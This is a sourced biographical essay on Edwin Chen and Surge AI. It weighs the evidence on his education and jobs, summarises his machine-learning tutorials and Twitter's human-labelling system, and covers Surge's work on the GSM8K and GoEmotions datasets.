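# Edwin Chen: from MIT mathematics to founding Surge AI

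## Education and jobs before Surge AI

Edwin Chen is an American data scientist who founded Surge AI in 2020 and is its chief executive. The company sells human-made training data and evaluations to AI model developers. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among Surge's clients. Chen says that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024 with fewer than 100 employees, and that it has never raised venture capital. Before Surge, he spent roughly a decade in data science and machine learning at larger companies.

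In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), Chen described Surge's business as teaching models "what's good and what's bad". Surge sells expert-written answers for a model to imitate, people's judgements on which of two answers is better, and scoring sheets for grading a model's work. Its newest product is the RL environment, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent learns by trial and error. Chen's example is an invented start-up with its own emails, Slack threads and code, whose servers go down. The model has to find and fix the fault, and it earns a reward if, for example, the repaired code passes a set of tests. Surge also measures how much its customers' models have improved.

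### Labelled data, human evaluation and RLHF

Chen worked with labelled data and human evaluation at Twitter and Google, years before he founded Surge. Surge now supplies human judgements for a later technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An example from his slides, *Human Evaluation for Google Play* (Chen, 2015), illustrates all three. A rater names a comic science-fiction novel by Douglas Adams as a recent favourite, and Google's Play Store recommends a textbook on health monitoring by a different Douglas Adams as a similar book. The rater marks it a "horrible suggestion".

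That verdict is a label. Labelled data is a collection of such examples, each marked by a person with the right answer, in this case whether two books go together. An engineer trains a model on most of the examples so that it learns to predict the verdict for pairs nobody has rated, then tests it on the rest. If people label the examples carelessly, the model learns their mistakes too.

The same human judgments can also be used to measure how good an existing system is. The usual alternative is to infer quality from logs, for example from the click-through rate (CTR), the share of people shown an item who click on it. In *Moving Beyond CTR*, Chen (2014) argued against trusting that number because clicks would probably soar if Amazon replaced all its book suggestions with pornography. Google has long used human evaluation in search. According to Surge AI's website, Google pays trained raters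 to score how relevant each result is to the query, and treats their score as one of its core measures.

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human judgement to train chatbots. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the best one. Developers typically train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers higher. In the bookshop case, the rater would choose between two lists of suggestions. Chen compares RLHF to learning to write by writing 55 essays and having someone tell you which one they liked most.

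### MIT

Chen said in an interview with Every (2026), a technology publication, that as a child he had expected to become a pure mathematician. According to Contrary Research, he took calculus in the eighth grade and won a full scholarship to Choate, a boarding school in Connecticut. He told Lenny's Podcast that he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because it was among the best places for mathematics and computer science, and because the linguist Noam Chomsky was there. He hoped to find a theory that would connect these fields.

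The short author notes under Chen's blog posts agree on the main subjects he studied. The note under *Improving Twitter Search with Real-Time Human Computation* (Chen and Jain) lists mathematics, computer science and linguistics. The one under *Surge*, his 2020 announcement of the company, lists "pure math and linguistics research", and the one under *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (Chen, 2022) adds theoretical computer science. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, also places him at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. It mentions research in linguistics and in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, but gives no dates for it.

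Accounts differ on when Chen left MIT and whether he graduated. MIT News, the university's news office, lists him as "Edwin Chen '08". The Org has him at MIT until 2010 and gives his degree as unspecified. Contrary Research writes that he left in his third year to work at Clarium, a hedge fund, and never returned. VnExpress' *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* calls him a graduate in its headline, but the article says only that he studied there.

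A class year shows when a student was due to finish and does not by itself prove that the student did. Chen's '08 is therefore compatible with Contrary's story. A student who entered in autumn 2004 would belong to the class of 2008 and reach the third year in 2006–07, so Chen could have left for Clarium then and kept the '08. The Org's 2010 date fits badly with both the class year and Contrary's story, unless he kept a research post at MIT after leaving his course, and no other source mentions one.

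Chen's own wording also slightly suggests that he left MIT without a degree. None of the three author notes mentions one. Neither does the official page for his 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, or the 2026 speaker biography from RAISE Summit, an AI conference. Both describe him as having "studied" at MIT. People with an MIT degree tend to mention it, so a decade of biographies that list only his subjects is some evidence that he doesn't have one. However, only Contrary Research states outright that he left early. The sources establish only that he belonged to the class of 2008, and none of them names a degree.

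### Microsoft Research, Clarium and Twitter

The author note under the Twitter search article gives the best outline of Chen's early jobs. After MIT, it lists speech recognition at Microsoft Research, quantitative trading at Clarium, advertising at Twitter and machine learning at Google. The order looks chronological and agrees with the dates from other evidence. Chen and Alpa Jain wrote the article for Twitter's engineering blog in January 2013, but the list of recent posts on the same page runs to October 2014, so Chen must have revised the note, including the mention of Google, at some point after he wrote the article.

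At Microsoft Research, Chen worked on speech recognition. The Org lists the post as a research internship, which would suit a student, but no source dates it. In the 2022 author note, however, Chen calls himself a former "AI, data science, and engineering lead" at five organisations, including Microsoft Research. Interns do not normally hold lead roles, so he probably applied one phrase to the whole list, which is a reason to be cautious about his titles at the other four.

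Clarium was the hedge fund of the technology investor Peter Thiel. Chen calls his work there "quant trading", and The Org lists it as algorithmic trading. Both terms mean using mathematical models, run by software, to decide what to buy and sell. No further details of the job have come out. Chen would have started at Clarium in about 2007 if he left MIT in his third year and his class year is a fair guide to when he entered, but both premises are uncertain. In 2020, he wrote that he had spent "a decade" working on real-world AI, which would put his move from finance into technology at around 2010.

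The earliest firm date in Chen's working life is March 2012, when Revolutions' *R, Twitter and McDonald's* (2012), a blog post about the statistical language R, introduced him as a data scientist at Twitter and quoted an interview he had given to MIT Technology Review. He said he would typically write a program in Scala that split a very large dataset across many machines, tidy the output with simple commands, and pass it to Python or R for analysis. He often pulled extra fields from a database along the way, and his findings frequently ended up in a machine learning model.

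At Twitter, Chen worked on advertising. In 2013, he and Jain described a system that sent suddenly popular searches to paid workers for labelling, partly to choose better ads, and they thanked the company's Revenue team for its help. They also wrote that Twitter used paid judges to measure the relevance of ads and the quality of search results, and to gather data for training and testing its models. So he was working with both labelled data and human evaluation by January 2013 at the latest.

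### Google, Dropbox and Facebook

Chen moved to Google at some point after the Twitter article. The Org lists his title as Core Science Manager, and Chen writes in his 2020 announcement that he built the human evaluation platform at YouTube, which Google owns. It is unclear when he joined. In October 2014 he published a test of online bookshops, using raters on a crowdsourcing platform he had built on his own. He called the suggestions in Google's Play Store "atrocious" and guessed at the reasons as an outsider would, which suggests he did not yet work at Google but does not rule it out.

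By 1 February 2015, the date on the Google Play slides, Chen was much closer to the company. The slides do not name his employer, but they compare his raters with the internal raters of a "Video Inventory Analytics team", which an outsider would have had trouble doing. On 500 videos, the team's own raters made 15 mistakes (3%) and Chen's made 3 (0.6%), a large gap given that it was his raters' first attempt at the task. He also said his workers were seven times cheaper and five times faster. All these figures are his own, from a presentation meant to win over other teams, and he does not explain how mistakes were identified.

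The rest of the presentation describes Chen's work on the Play Store's recommendations for books, apps and music. He had people rate the recommendations, then used their complaints to develop fixes: a model to tell apart authors who share a name, a penalty for badly reviewed books, and a detector to stop the store from recommending the second volume of a series. He proposed that people correct the recommendations for the most popular titles by hand until the models improved. Raters also tried the store itself, and one could not find the next episode of *Game of Thrones* because the page cut off the titles. Chen offered to have 100,000 apps sorted into categories within a couple of days, and to recruit workers from groups as specific as Korean Android users who were also heavy PlayStation players.

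Chen wrote in the slides that with "the full power of the human brain available" there was no reason to stop at labelling pictures of cats. Ten years later, on Lenny's Podcast, he used nearly the same words to explain what had frustrated him at the big companies. The slides date from five years before Surge AI existed, which is evidence that he didn't later reshape this memory to fit the company, as founders often do.

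Chen's job at Dropbox, the file-storage company, is the least documented of those he held before Surge AI. The Org lists him as Director of Data Science there, and Chen includes it among the places where he was an "AI & engineering lead", but no source describes a project. When he complained in 2020 about years of waiting for usable labels, he named Google, Facebook and Twitter but not Dropbox. The conference and podcast biographies also omit it.

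Chen's time at Facebook is only a little better documented. According to VnExpress, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, he built recommendation and search algorithms there and helped find the data needed to train them. The Org lists him as an AI specialist. The podcast's official page lists him as a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter, while VnExpress lists him as a machine-learning engineer at all three. Because his titles vary by source, his duties are a better guide where they are given. The older author note omits Dropbox and Facebook, but the 2020 note includes them, which places both jobs after his move to Google and before Surge.

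### The last job before Surge

Contrary Research writes that Chen left Twitter in 2020 to start Surge AI. The Org lists his earlier jobs, in order, as Clarium, Twitter, Google, Dropbox and Facebook. The early part of that order matches Chen's own note, which also puts Twitter before Google. If he left Twitter for Google after 2013 and also left Twitter in 2020, he must have worked at Twitter twice.

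No source states this outright, but his duties suggest it. Around 2012 he worked on advertising. The Washington Post reported in October 2022, in an article about planned job cuts at Twitter, that he had overseen the company's spam and health metrics ("health" was Twitter's word for how civil and honest the conversation on the site was). That is a different and more senior job. It also fits with who later joined him at Surge. Andrew Mauboussin, who had led Twitter's work on spam and integrity, became Surge's first engineer in August 2020, and Contrary traces Surge's approach to the two men's shared background in content moderation at Twitter.

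The Org lists each employer only once, so if Chen had returned to Twitter, the list would omit his second period there and show Facebook last. It also dates the start of Surge to January 2020, whereas Chen ties the decision to the arrival of COVID. He probably did return to Twitter and stay until 2020, which would place Facebook between Google and his second period at Twitter. Alternatively, he oversaw spam metrics during his first years at Twitter, and Contrary is wrong about his last employer. A dated statement from Chen, Twitter or Facebook would settle the question. No source gives his starting or leaving dates for Dropbox or Facebook, or the date he left Google, and his employer is uncertain for every month between February 2015 and 2020.

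## The technical blog and the Twitter search system

Chen's blog gives a clearer record of his early work than his jobs do. He lists 32 posts from before he announced Surge in 2020, 28 of them published by January 2013, when he was working at Twitter. Most explain a statistical or machine learning method, work through a data contest, or look for patterns in public data. The posts closest to what Surge sells are two later ones, from 2013 and 2014, about paying people to make judgements that software makes badly.

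### Tutorials

Chen usually starts a tutorial with an everyday example and brings in the mathematics afterwards. He did this in *Introduction to Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Chen, 2011), posted on 22 August 2011. Latent Dirichlet allocation finds the topics that run through a set of texts without a predefined list of topics.

Chen uses five sentences: two about eating things like broccoli and bananas, two about chinchillas and kittens, and a last one about a cute hamster munching on broccoli. If set to find two topics, the method might return one in which "broccoli" makes up 30% of the words and "bananas" 15%, and another in which "kittens" and "cute" make up 20% each. It might then score the hamster sentence as 60% the first topic and 40% the second. The output is only lists of words and percentages, so a person has to interpret them as food and cute animals.

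The method assumes that someone wrote each text in an odd way: they chose a mix of topics, then produced each word by drawing a topic from the mix and a word from that topic. Word order plays no part, and Chen's sample of such a text is "broccoli panda adorable cherries eating". The algorithm works backwards from the real texts to topics that could have produced them. It first assigns every word to a topic at random. Then it goes through the words one by one, treats all the other assignments as correct, and draws a new topic for the word in hand. The chance of drawing topic t is proportional to

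p(t | document) × p(word | t)

The first factor is the share of the document's words that currently belong to topic t. The second is the share of topic t's words, across all documents, that are this word.

Here is an example of reassigning one word, "broccoli" in the hamster sentence, with invented numbers. Suppose that, leaving out words like "at" and "this", the sentence has four other words, one currently in the food topic and three in the animal topic. The sentence is part of a larger collection, in which "broccoli" makes up 20% of the food topic and 2% of the animal topic.

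| Topic | p(topic given sentence) | p("broccoli" given topic) | Product | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 77% |
| Animals | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 23% |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.065. The animal topic is three times as common as the food topic in the rest of the sentence, but "broccoli" is ten times as common in the food topic, so the algorithm usually assigns the word to food. It then moves to the next word. After many passes the assignments mostly stop changing, and counting them gives the topics and the mix of topics in each document.

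Chen mentions that he leaves out the "priors", which are small amounts added to every count. In his own example, "broccoli" appears only twice in the five sentences, so if one occurrence is being reassigned and the other is in the food topic, the animal topic contains none. Without priors, the animal topic's product would be zero and the word could not move there. The priors prevent this by keeping every product above zero.

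Chen had also run the method on the emails of Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska. It scored one email as 90% about wildlife and 10% about the presidential campaign. He named the topics himself, and one of them, "Education/Waste", combines two subjects that most readers would consider separate. He does not report asking anyone else whether the topics made sense.

Anyone using latent Dirichlet allocation also has to choose the number of topics in advance. Chen addressed the same problem in clustering, or sorting data into groups, in *Infinite Mixture Models with Nonparametric Bayes and the Dirichlet Process* (Chen, 2012), posted between January and July 2012. A Dirichlet process mixture lets the number of groups grow with the data. Chen explains it with a restaurant where each new customer either joins a table, with probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a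 new one. The chance of a new table is α/(n + α), where n is the number of people already seated in the restaurant and α controls how readily new groups form. With α = 1 and nine people seated, the tenth customer has a one in ten chance of starting a new table. When Chen ran the method on the nutrition facts for McDonald's menu, it found about 11 groups. Several were sauces, and one contained only the fruit and maple oatmeal.

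*Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Chen, 2012), a tutorial posted on 3 January 2012, uses the example of labelling snapshots of Justin Bieber's day. A close-up of a mouth could show singing or eating, but the previous picture often shows which. A conditional random field therefore scores a whole sequence of labels at once. An engineer writes the rules, such as, in part-of-speech tagging, that a word ending in "-ly" tends to be an adverb. The model learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each rule, then adds up the weights for each possible sequence and turns the totals into probabilities.

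In *Exploring LSTMs* (Chen, 2017), from May 2017, the pictures come from a film, and the model learns for itself what to keep track of. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory as it goes:

new memory = (share to keep × old memory) + (share to save × new information)

The network learns to set both shares at each step, so it can drop the location when a scene ends but keep the fact that a character has died. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, have since largely replaced LSTMs.

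In the second half of the post, Chen investigates what single units inside such networks do. He trained a network with ten units to read a run of a's and reply with the same number of b's, using runs of up to ten. It still counted correctly at 18, but given 19 a's it wrote 18 b's. One unit's value tracked the count. In a separate copying task, he first thought one unit recorded that the sequence had begun with a "b". On a closer look, it was active whenever the *next* letter was going to be a "b", and he corrected his explanation in the post. He also warned readers that he was "anthropomorphizing quite a bit".

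### Contests and public data

The Netflix Prize was a public contest to predict how people would rate films. Chen wrote about it after reading the winners' papers. He posted a rough draft of some notes, *Netflix Prize Summary* (Chen, 2011), in March 2011, and a full overview, *Winning the Netflix Prize* (Chen), between August 2011 and January 2012. In his main example, Alice gives *Inception* four stars. The average rating is 3.1, Alice usually rates films 0.5 lower than other people do, and the film gets 0.7 more than other films on average. The predicted rating is therefore 3.3 stars. Only the remaining 0.7 reflects Alice's particular taste for *Inception*, and the complicated models should try to predict this part.

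Chen quotes the winners as saying that these simple corrections probably mattered at least as much as any modelling breakthrough. Their final entry combined more than 500 models, but they had written earlier in the contest that fewer than 50 would have been enough for their winning 2007 score.

Chen entered Facebook's 2012 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, and says he won one of the prizes. Facebook supplied part of a social network, and contestants had to predict the missing links, meaning whom else each user followed. *Edge Prediction in a Social Graph* (Chen, 2012), posted on 31 July 2012, describes how he first narrowed down the possible links. One of his two methods simulated a random walk through the network from a given user. At each step the walk either moves to a random neighbour or jumps back to the start, and the users it reaches most often become the candidates.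 Chen then computed about 30 facts about each pair of users, such as whether the candidate already followed the user, and fed them to a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Chen also built a tool for viewing the network around individual users. With it, he found that one of his similarity measures gave people high scores simply because they had very few connections, a flaw that an overall accuracy score would not have revealed. He then made a corrected version that lowered their scores.

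Chen had less success distinguishing meanings in *Soda vs. Pop with Twitter* (Chen, 2012), from 6 July 2012, which maps what people call soft drinks. He collected tweets that had a location and contained "soda", "pop" or "coke", kept those with phrases such as "drink a pop", and tried to remove those about the Coca-Cola brand. He grouped nearby tweets and coloured each group by the word that was most unusually common there. In the United States, "coke" was strong in the South, "soda" in the Northeast and far West, and "pop" in the Midwest. A survey-based map showed much the same pattern.

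The world map was much weaker. When FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, featured it, readers objected that Chen had only looked for three words. One wrote that Australians mostly say "soft drink", which was not one of the three, so the map showed them saying "coke". Others pointed out that in their countries "coke" just means Coca-Cola. Chen conceded this in the post and added a second map with "fizzy drink", "mineral" and "tonic".

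### Human computation at Twitter

Chen could not tell by matching phrases whether "coke" meant any soft drink or one brand. Twitter's search engine had the same kind of problem with new queries, and only a few hours to solve it before people stopped searching for them. In their post of 8 January 2013, Chen and Jain described a system that asked people what such queries meant.

Their main example is "Big Bird", the *Sesame Street* character. Searches for it jumped on 3 October 2012, when Mitt Romney mentioned it in a presidential debate while proposing to cut funding for public television. The system would handle such a query as follows:

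1. Every search goes into a log. Storm, a system that processes data as it arrives, reads the log and keeps a count for each query. Older batch systems often took hours to do this.
2. Storm checks whether the query has suddenly become popular, taking into account how recent the searches are and where they come from. "Big Bird" might normally get no searches at all, so the jump stands out.
3. Twitter's software sends the query to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and keeps checking for a reply.
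4. A worker, whom Chen and Jain call a judge, answers a few questions. What category does the query belong to? Is it a person or an event? Are there likely to be interesting pictures? For "Big Bird", the judge picks politics.
5. The answer goes to the models that choose tweets and ads. The next person to search for "Big Bird" can then get an ad from one of the presidential candidates instead of one for *Dora the Explorer*, a children's cartoon.

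This is human computation, in which software sends one step of its work to a person and uses the answer automatically. The system also sent some queries back to the judges later, because a query's meaning can change. People who search for "Clint Eastwood" usually want his films, but during the 2012 Republican convention they may have wanted politics. The system left out non-English queries, as HuffPost noted when it covered the post in January 2013.

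Although press reports presented the system mainly as a way to improve search, Chen and Jain emphasized advertising at least as much. They write that the questions help Twitter "serve better ads", and one check in Storm was whether an ad was already running against the query.

Much of the post explains who the judges were. Twitter used a small standing pool that it had picked from the best workers on Mechanical Turk. Its own staff could also do good work, but most of them worked fixed hours, while news can break at any time, and hiring more of them was slow. Twitter could get far more workers by using Amazon's standard filters or an outside company such as CrowdFlower, but careless workers kept getting through, and constant turnover made workers hard to train. Members of the standing pool already knew the questions, and they lived in different places, so someone was nearly always available.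 They could ask Twitter for help in forums and chatrooms, and they sometimes suggested categories that its engineers had missed.

The usual way to catch careless workers is to hide gold-standard items, tasks with a known answer, among the real ones. Chen and Jain say this was not enough because good items take time and money to write, and because the method fails for open-ended research questions that workers answer in their own words. It is easy to check automatically whether someone ticked "politics", but much harder to check an explanation of which Harry people mean when they search for "Happy Birthday Harry", since two good answers can use different words. Chen and Jain say that statistical methods for finding good workers had the same weakness.

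Because Twitter trusted its pool, it acted on the first answer without waiting for a second judge to confirm it. That saved time but left nobody to catch a mistake. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a question has two possible answers and each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three would be right about 97% of the time, and a single judge would make more than three times as many mistakes.

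Chen and Jain do not report how accurate their judges were, how long an answer took to arrive, or whether search results or ads got better. They say they could ask for thousands of judgements before lunch and have them by the time they got back, which suggests the pool was fast but doesn't show how quickly it handled a single new query. The post is good evidence that Twitter built the system and of why it chose this design, but it doesn't show that the design worked better than the alternatives.

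Talking Points Memo's *Inside Twitter's Human Search Army*, published that week, reported that Twitter declined to say how many workers it used, how it evaluated them or what it paid. A spokesperson said that Twitter had launched the system recently, so there may not have been many results to report yet. As a sample of its judges' quality, Twitter offered a singing telegram they had made, which is little evidence of how well they categorise searches.

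The man who sang it told Talking Points Memo that he was a full-time special education teacher who did Mechanical Turk work on the side. Six months earlier he had written in a workers' forum about finishing a couple of thousand tasks over a weekend without knowing whether he would be paid. He later explained that he was joking about the risks and that this was not typical for experienced workers, who choose their tasks carefully.

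### The case against click-through rate

At Twitter, Chen had people explain what search queries meant. In *Moving Beyond CTR*, published on 7 October 2014, he argued that companies should also use people to measure the quality of their products. He wrote that click-through rate can fall when a product improves. Someone who searches for Barack Obama's date of birth should find it on the results page without clicking. (Surge AI later reused this example on its website.) On eBay, more clicks may mean that people are having trouble finding what they want. Revenue has a similar flaw, since a shop could raise it temporarily by suggesting more expensive books but lose customers later.

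Clicks also don't show what is wrong. One of Chen's raters had loved a fantasy novel by Robin Hobb, and two of the three books Amazon suggested next were later volumes of series the rater hadn't started. The rater noticed this straight away, but Amazon didn't mention it next to the suggestions, so people would have clicked on them just as often as on first volumes.

Chen then tested three online bookshops. He asked "a couple hundred" of his own workers to choose a book they had enjoyed in the past year and find it on Amazon. Each worker rated the first three related books by other authors on a four-point scale, from "Great suggestion. I'd definitely buy it" to "Terrible suggestion", and explained each rating. He had raters do the same for Barnes & Noble and Google's Play Store.

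For Amazon's first suggestion, 47% of raters said they would definitely buy the book and another 29% said they might. Across all three suggestions, 68% of Amazon's ratings were positive, compared with 58% for Barnes & Noble. Raters called 51% of Google's suggestions terrible.

Google's result is too poor to be due to chance. Amazon's lead over Barnes & Noble is probably real but could be partly luck. If about 200 people rated each shop, and each person's three ratings tend to be similar, the ten-point gap is only about twice the standard error. Google's score also combines two problems. When Chen had raters sort its bad suggestions by cause, 45% were completely unrelated to the original book, and in another 32% of cases Google made no suggestion. He guessed that Google's catalogue was small, which a better algorithm would not fix.

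Chen points out that people who choose their own book tend to choose popular ones, so the test is less informative about the rest of the catalogue. The lack of click data from the three shops is a bigger gap. The test shows that people can tell good suggestions from bad ones and explain the difference, but Chen relies on hypothetical examples to argue that clicks would have ranked the shops differently. He was also not a neutral party, since he had built his own crowdsourcing platform and ended the post by inviting companies that used such services to contact him.

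He wanted to use human ratings alongside clicks and revenue, partly because raters could judge a change in a couple of hours, while a live test might take weeks. To compare two versions of a product, he recommended showing both to a judge and asking which was better, because people find that easier than giving a score. He also suggested that an advertising company could collect hundreds of thousands of human judgements, train a model on them, and use its predictions to help choose ads. RLHF later combined side-by-side comparison with training a model on human judgements.

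By 2022 Chen was making the same case from his own experience. He wrote that optimising for engagement at Facebook had made Hooters the top result for restaurants in Houston. Facebook has since moved some way towards his position. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the company now uses surveys of its own users, in addition to likes and watch time, to choose short videos. Chen had mostly proposed paid raters. Meta also reports that the change raised both engagement and satisfaction, so the two don't always conflict, although they do in most of Chen's examples.

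## Founding Surge AI, 2020 to 2022

Chen announced Surge AI on his blog on 30 November 2020, in his first post since the one on LSTMs in 2017. He called the company "MTurk 2.0", meaning Mechanical Turk with better workers and much more attention to quality.

### The announcement

Chen wrote that getting trustworthy labelled data had been one of his biggest obstacles at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In-house labellers had backlogs and took months. They often did poor work, partly because their only software was an Excel spreadsheet, which made it hard to monitor or motivate them. He found outside companies worse. His team once waited three months for 10,000 rows of labelled text and found that half the labels were "complete spam". He doesn't name the employer or the supplier.

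He has since told a similar story about Facebook. According to VnExpress, he needed 50,000 correctly labelled businesses to train a system to tell a grocery store from a restaurant, for example. An outside firm took six months and mislabelled restaurants as coffee shops and coffee shops as hospitals. The amounts and the kind of data differ between the two stories, so they probably describe separate incidents. Both rest on Chen's word, but he and Jain had made a similar complaint about outside suppliers in 2013, long before he had Surge to promote.

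Chen also wrote that he had built the human evaluation platforms at YouTube and Twitter to fix these problems. The article on Twitter's pool of judges supports his claim about Twitter, but describes the work as joint. The only evidence for YouTube is his 2015 slides, which don't describe a company-wide platform.

Chen traced the decision to start a company to the pandemic, when "a huge educated population" was suddenly out of work or stuck at home. Two workers Surge later profiled partly fit this description. One had a doctorate in biochemistry and liked earning money from home during the pandemic. The other was a semi-retired engineer who said he would otherwise probably drive for Uber. Neither mentioned losing a job to COVID, and they may not be typical, since Surge chose whom to profile.

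The announcement also lists early results. These are a seller's figures, and Chen gives no method for any of them:

- Surge had grown tenfold in six months. He doesn't say whether he means revenue, customers or labels. Six months earlier the company was at most a few months old, so it could have started from almost nothing.
- Customers had improved their models' performance by 50% just by having Surge relabel their existing data. That could mean that a model's accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, or that its errors fell from 10% to 5%, and he doesn't say how many customers saw such a gain. A large gain is plausible if half of a customer's old labels were spam.
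- Waiting times for new labels had dropped from between three and six months to a few days.

### Money, staff and first customers

Chen started Surge with his own money. In a 2025 Forbes profile, partly preserved on QOSHE as *The AI Billionaire You've Never Heard Of*, he said he used "a couple million" dollars in savings from his years at large technology companies. Latka, a business website, gives $300,000 instead, but the Forbes figure is more reliable because the profile quotes Chen directly. Latka also says he launched Surge from a San Francisco apartment in May 2020, although according to Forbes he had left the Bay Area about two years before.

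Chen told Forbes that Surge had been profitable from nearly the first day, and Surge AI claims in a job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, that it was profitable from the first day. Henry, in the newsletter *Henry's Best Hits*, reports that a team of two or three was bringing in at least $10 million in revenue within a year of launch. If these claims are true, Surge can't have depended on Chen's savings for long. Surge is a private company, and no accounts from those years are public.

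The size of the team, at least, fits other accounts. Mauboussin, the first engineer, joined in August 2020, and Bradley Webb, now chief operating officer, became the third employee in 2021, according to Sylvain's *Bradley Webb*, a profile for the business school where Webb studied. According to Surge AI's *Creators of Thought*, a page of staff biographies, Mauboussin's work at Twitter had also included counterintelligence, Webb had led integrity and data operations teams at Facebook, and Jefferson Lee, an early hire who ran Surge's machine learning products, came from Airbnb's trust and safety team. All three had worked on keeping abuse off large websites, which requires many human judgements about ambiguous cases.

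Chen told Inc. magazine, in remarks that VnExpress quotes, that Surge's first customers worked in search, recommendation and content moderation. He had worked on all three himself. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI first did business with Surge in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022.

Most of Surge's tasks in 2020 must have been short, and the move to long, expert work probably came later, with customers like OpenAI. In the 2020 announcement, Chen wrote that Surge labelled millions of images and pieces of text every week and offered "core image recognition". Two million half-hour tasks would take a million hours, or a week's work for 25,000 full-time people. In later accounts, though, Surge avoided simple work from the beginning. Henry writes that Chen passed over 30-second tasks that anyone could do and took on work that needed expertise and lasted from 30 minutes to several hours.

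### GSM8K

The best early evidence of Surge's quality is GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and that anyone can download and check. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the problems as taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and says "a bright middle school student" should always get them right. OpenAI used 7,500 for training and kept 1,000 for testing. The problems were hard for the models of the time. OpenAI reported that its new system got 55% on a set of them, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 got 60%.

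OpenAI and Surge describe Surge's share of the work differently. Cobbe and colleagues write that they got the first thousand problems from freelancers on Upwork and then used Surge to scale up. If all of those stayed in the final dataset, about 7,500 would have come from Surge. They also thank Surge's team for "performing the GSM8K data collection". In *How Surge AI Built OpenAI's GSM8K Dataset of 8,500 Math Problems*, Chen credits Surge with the whole dataset and doesn't mention Upwork.

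His post gives the fuller description of how people wrote the problems. Under OpenAI's short instructions, every answer had to be a whole number, the sums had to be easy enough to do in one's head, and nobody could use the same setting twice. Surge picked workers with degrees in mathematics, science or engineering, and another qualified worker reviewed each newcomer's first five problems. OpenAI also offered starter problems written by its language model GPT-3, but many made no sense. In one, the solver had to find John's favourite number, given only that it was the square root of George's least favourite number. Most workers found it easier to write problems from scratch.

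Surge then looked for problems that were too alike. Its software turned each problem into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how closely every two lists pointed in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a score near 1 means the problems are nearly the same. With 8,500 problems there are about 36 million pairs, too many for people to compare. Surge threw out problems that scored above a set threshold. In one rejected pair, the first problem was about the cost of soda and water and the second about the cost of pens and pencils, but the calculation was the same.

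To check the answers, workers solved problems that other people had written. Surge AI says that two people solved each problem and that it rechecked any problem where either disagreed with the original answer. This was meant to catch ambiguous problems as well as arithmetic errors. In one problem, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and the solver must work out how much his blankets warm him up. The answer depends on whether the bed already had a blanket on it.

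Cobbe and colleagues fixed or discarded the problems on which people disagreed, then had workers solve a smaller sample. The workers disagreed on 1.7% of those problems. The researchers estimated that the same share of all the problems had serious errors or ambiguities, and warned that more might have subtle ones.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) independently found more errors in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave 300 GSM8K problems to several AI models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty problems at 5%, but its detailed count is 26 badly written problems and one wrong answer, or 9%. Both figures are well above 1.7%, and both are minimums, because the researchers didn't inspect problems for which every model's answer was marked correct.

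Only one of the 27 had a wrong answer that the researchers could simply correct. The rest had faulty questions, which are hard to catch by checking whether people agree on the answer. In one of them, a farmer has ten stalls with 20 cows each and shares 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". Two careful people could ignore the contradiction, add two cows to each stall, and agree that eight stalls hold 176. Surge's process therefore produced very accurate arithmetic but less reliable wording. By the same count, 10% of the problems in SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, were faulty, so GSM8K was about typical of its kind. Surge wasn't solely responsible for these results, since OpenAI wrote the instructions, did some of the checking and got the first thousand problems elsewhere.

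GSM8K was still useful for years, and Google's researchers adopted it. A few per cent of faulty problems hardly mattered when the best system solved about half the test. By the time Vendrow and colleagues checked it, models were scoring about 95%, so the faulty problems accounted for many of their remaining "mistakes".

### The GoEmotions recheck

In July 2022 Surge tested the labels in GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments, each marked with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Three people labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of them agreed on any emotion (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, *GoEmotions*, 2020). All 82 labellers were native English speakers from India, and they saw each comment without the name of the forum or the post it replied to.

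In *30% of Google's Emotions Dataset is Mislabeled*, Chen reported that Surge had noticed problems with the data when it tried to train a model on it. Surge asked its own workers whether the original emotion label was "reasonably accurate" for each of 1,000 randomly chosen comments. They found "strong errors" in 308.

Some of the labels are hard to defend. "These 2 are repulsive little kids" was labelled "approval", "hell yeah my brother" was labelled "annoyance", and the sarcastic "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." was labelled "love". Another comment, about someone's "traps" hiding the sun, is baffling without knowing that it comes from a bodybuilding forum and refers to the trapezius muscles. Surge AI blamed the missing context and the labellers' unfamiliarity with American slang, politics and jokes. These explanations are plausible guesses, and Surge usually marks them with "likely".

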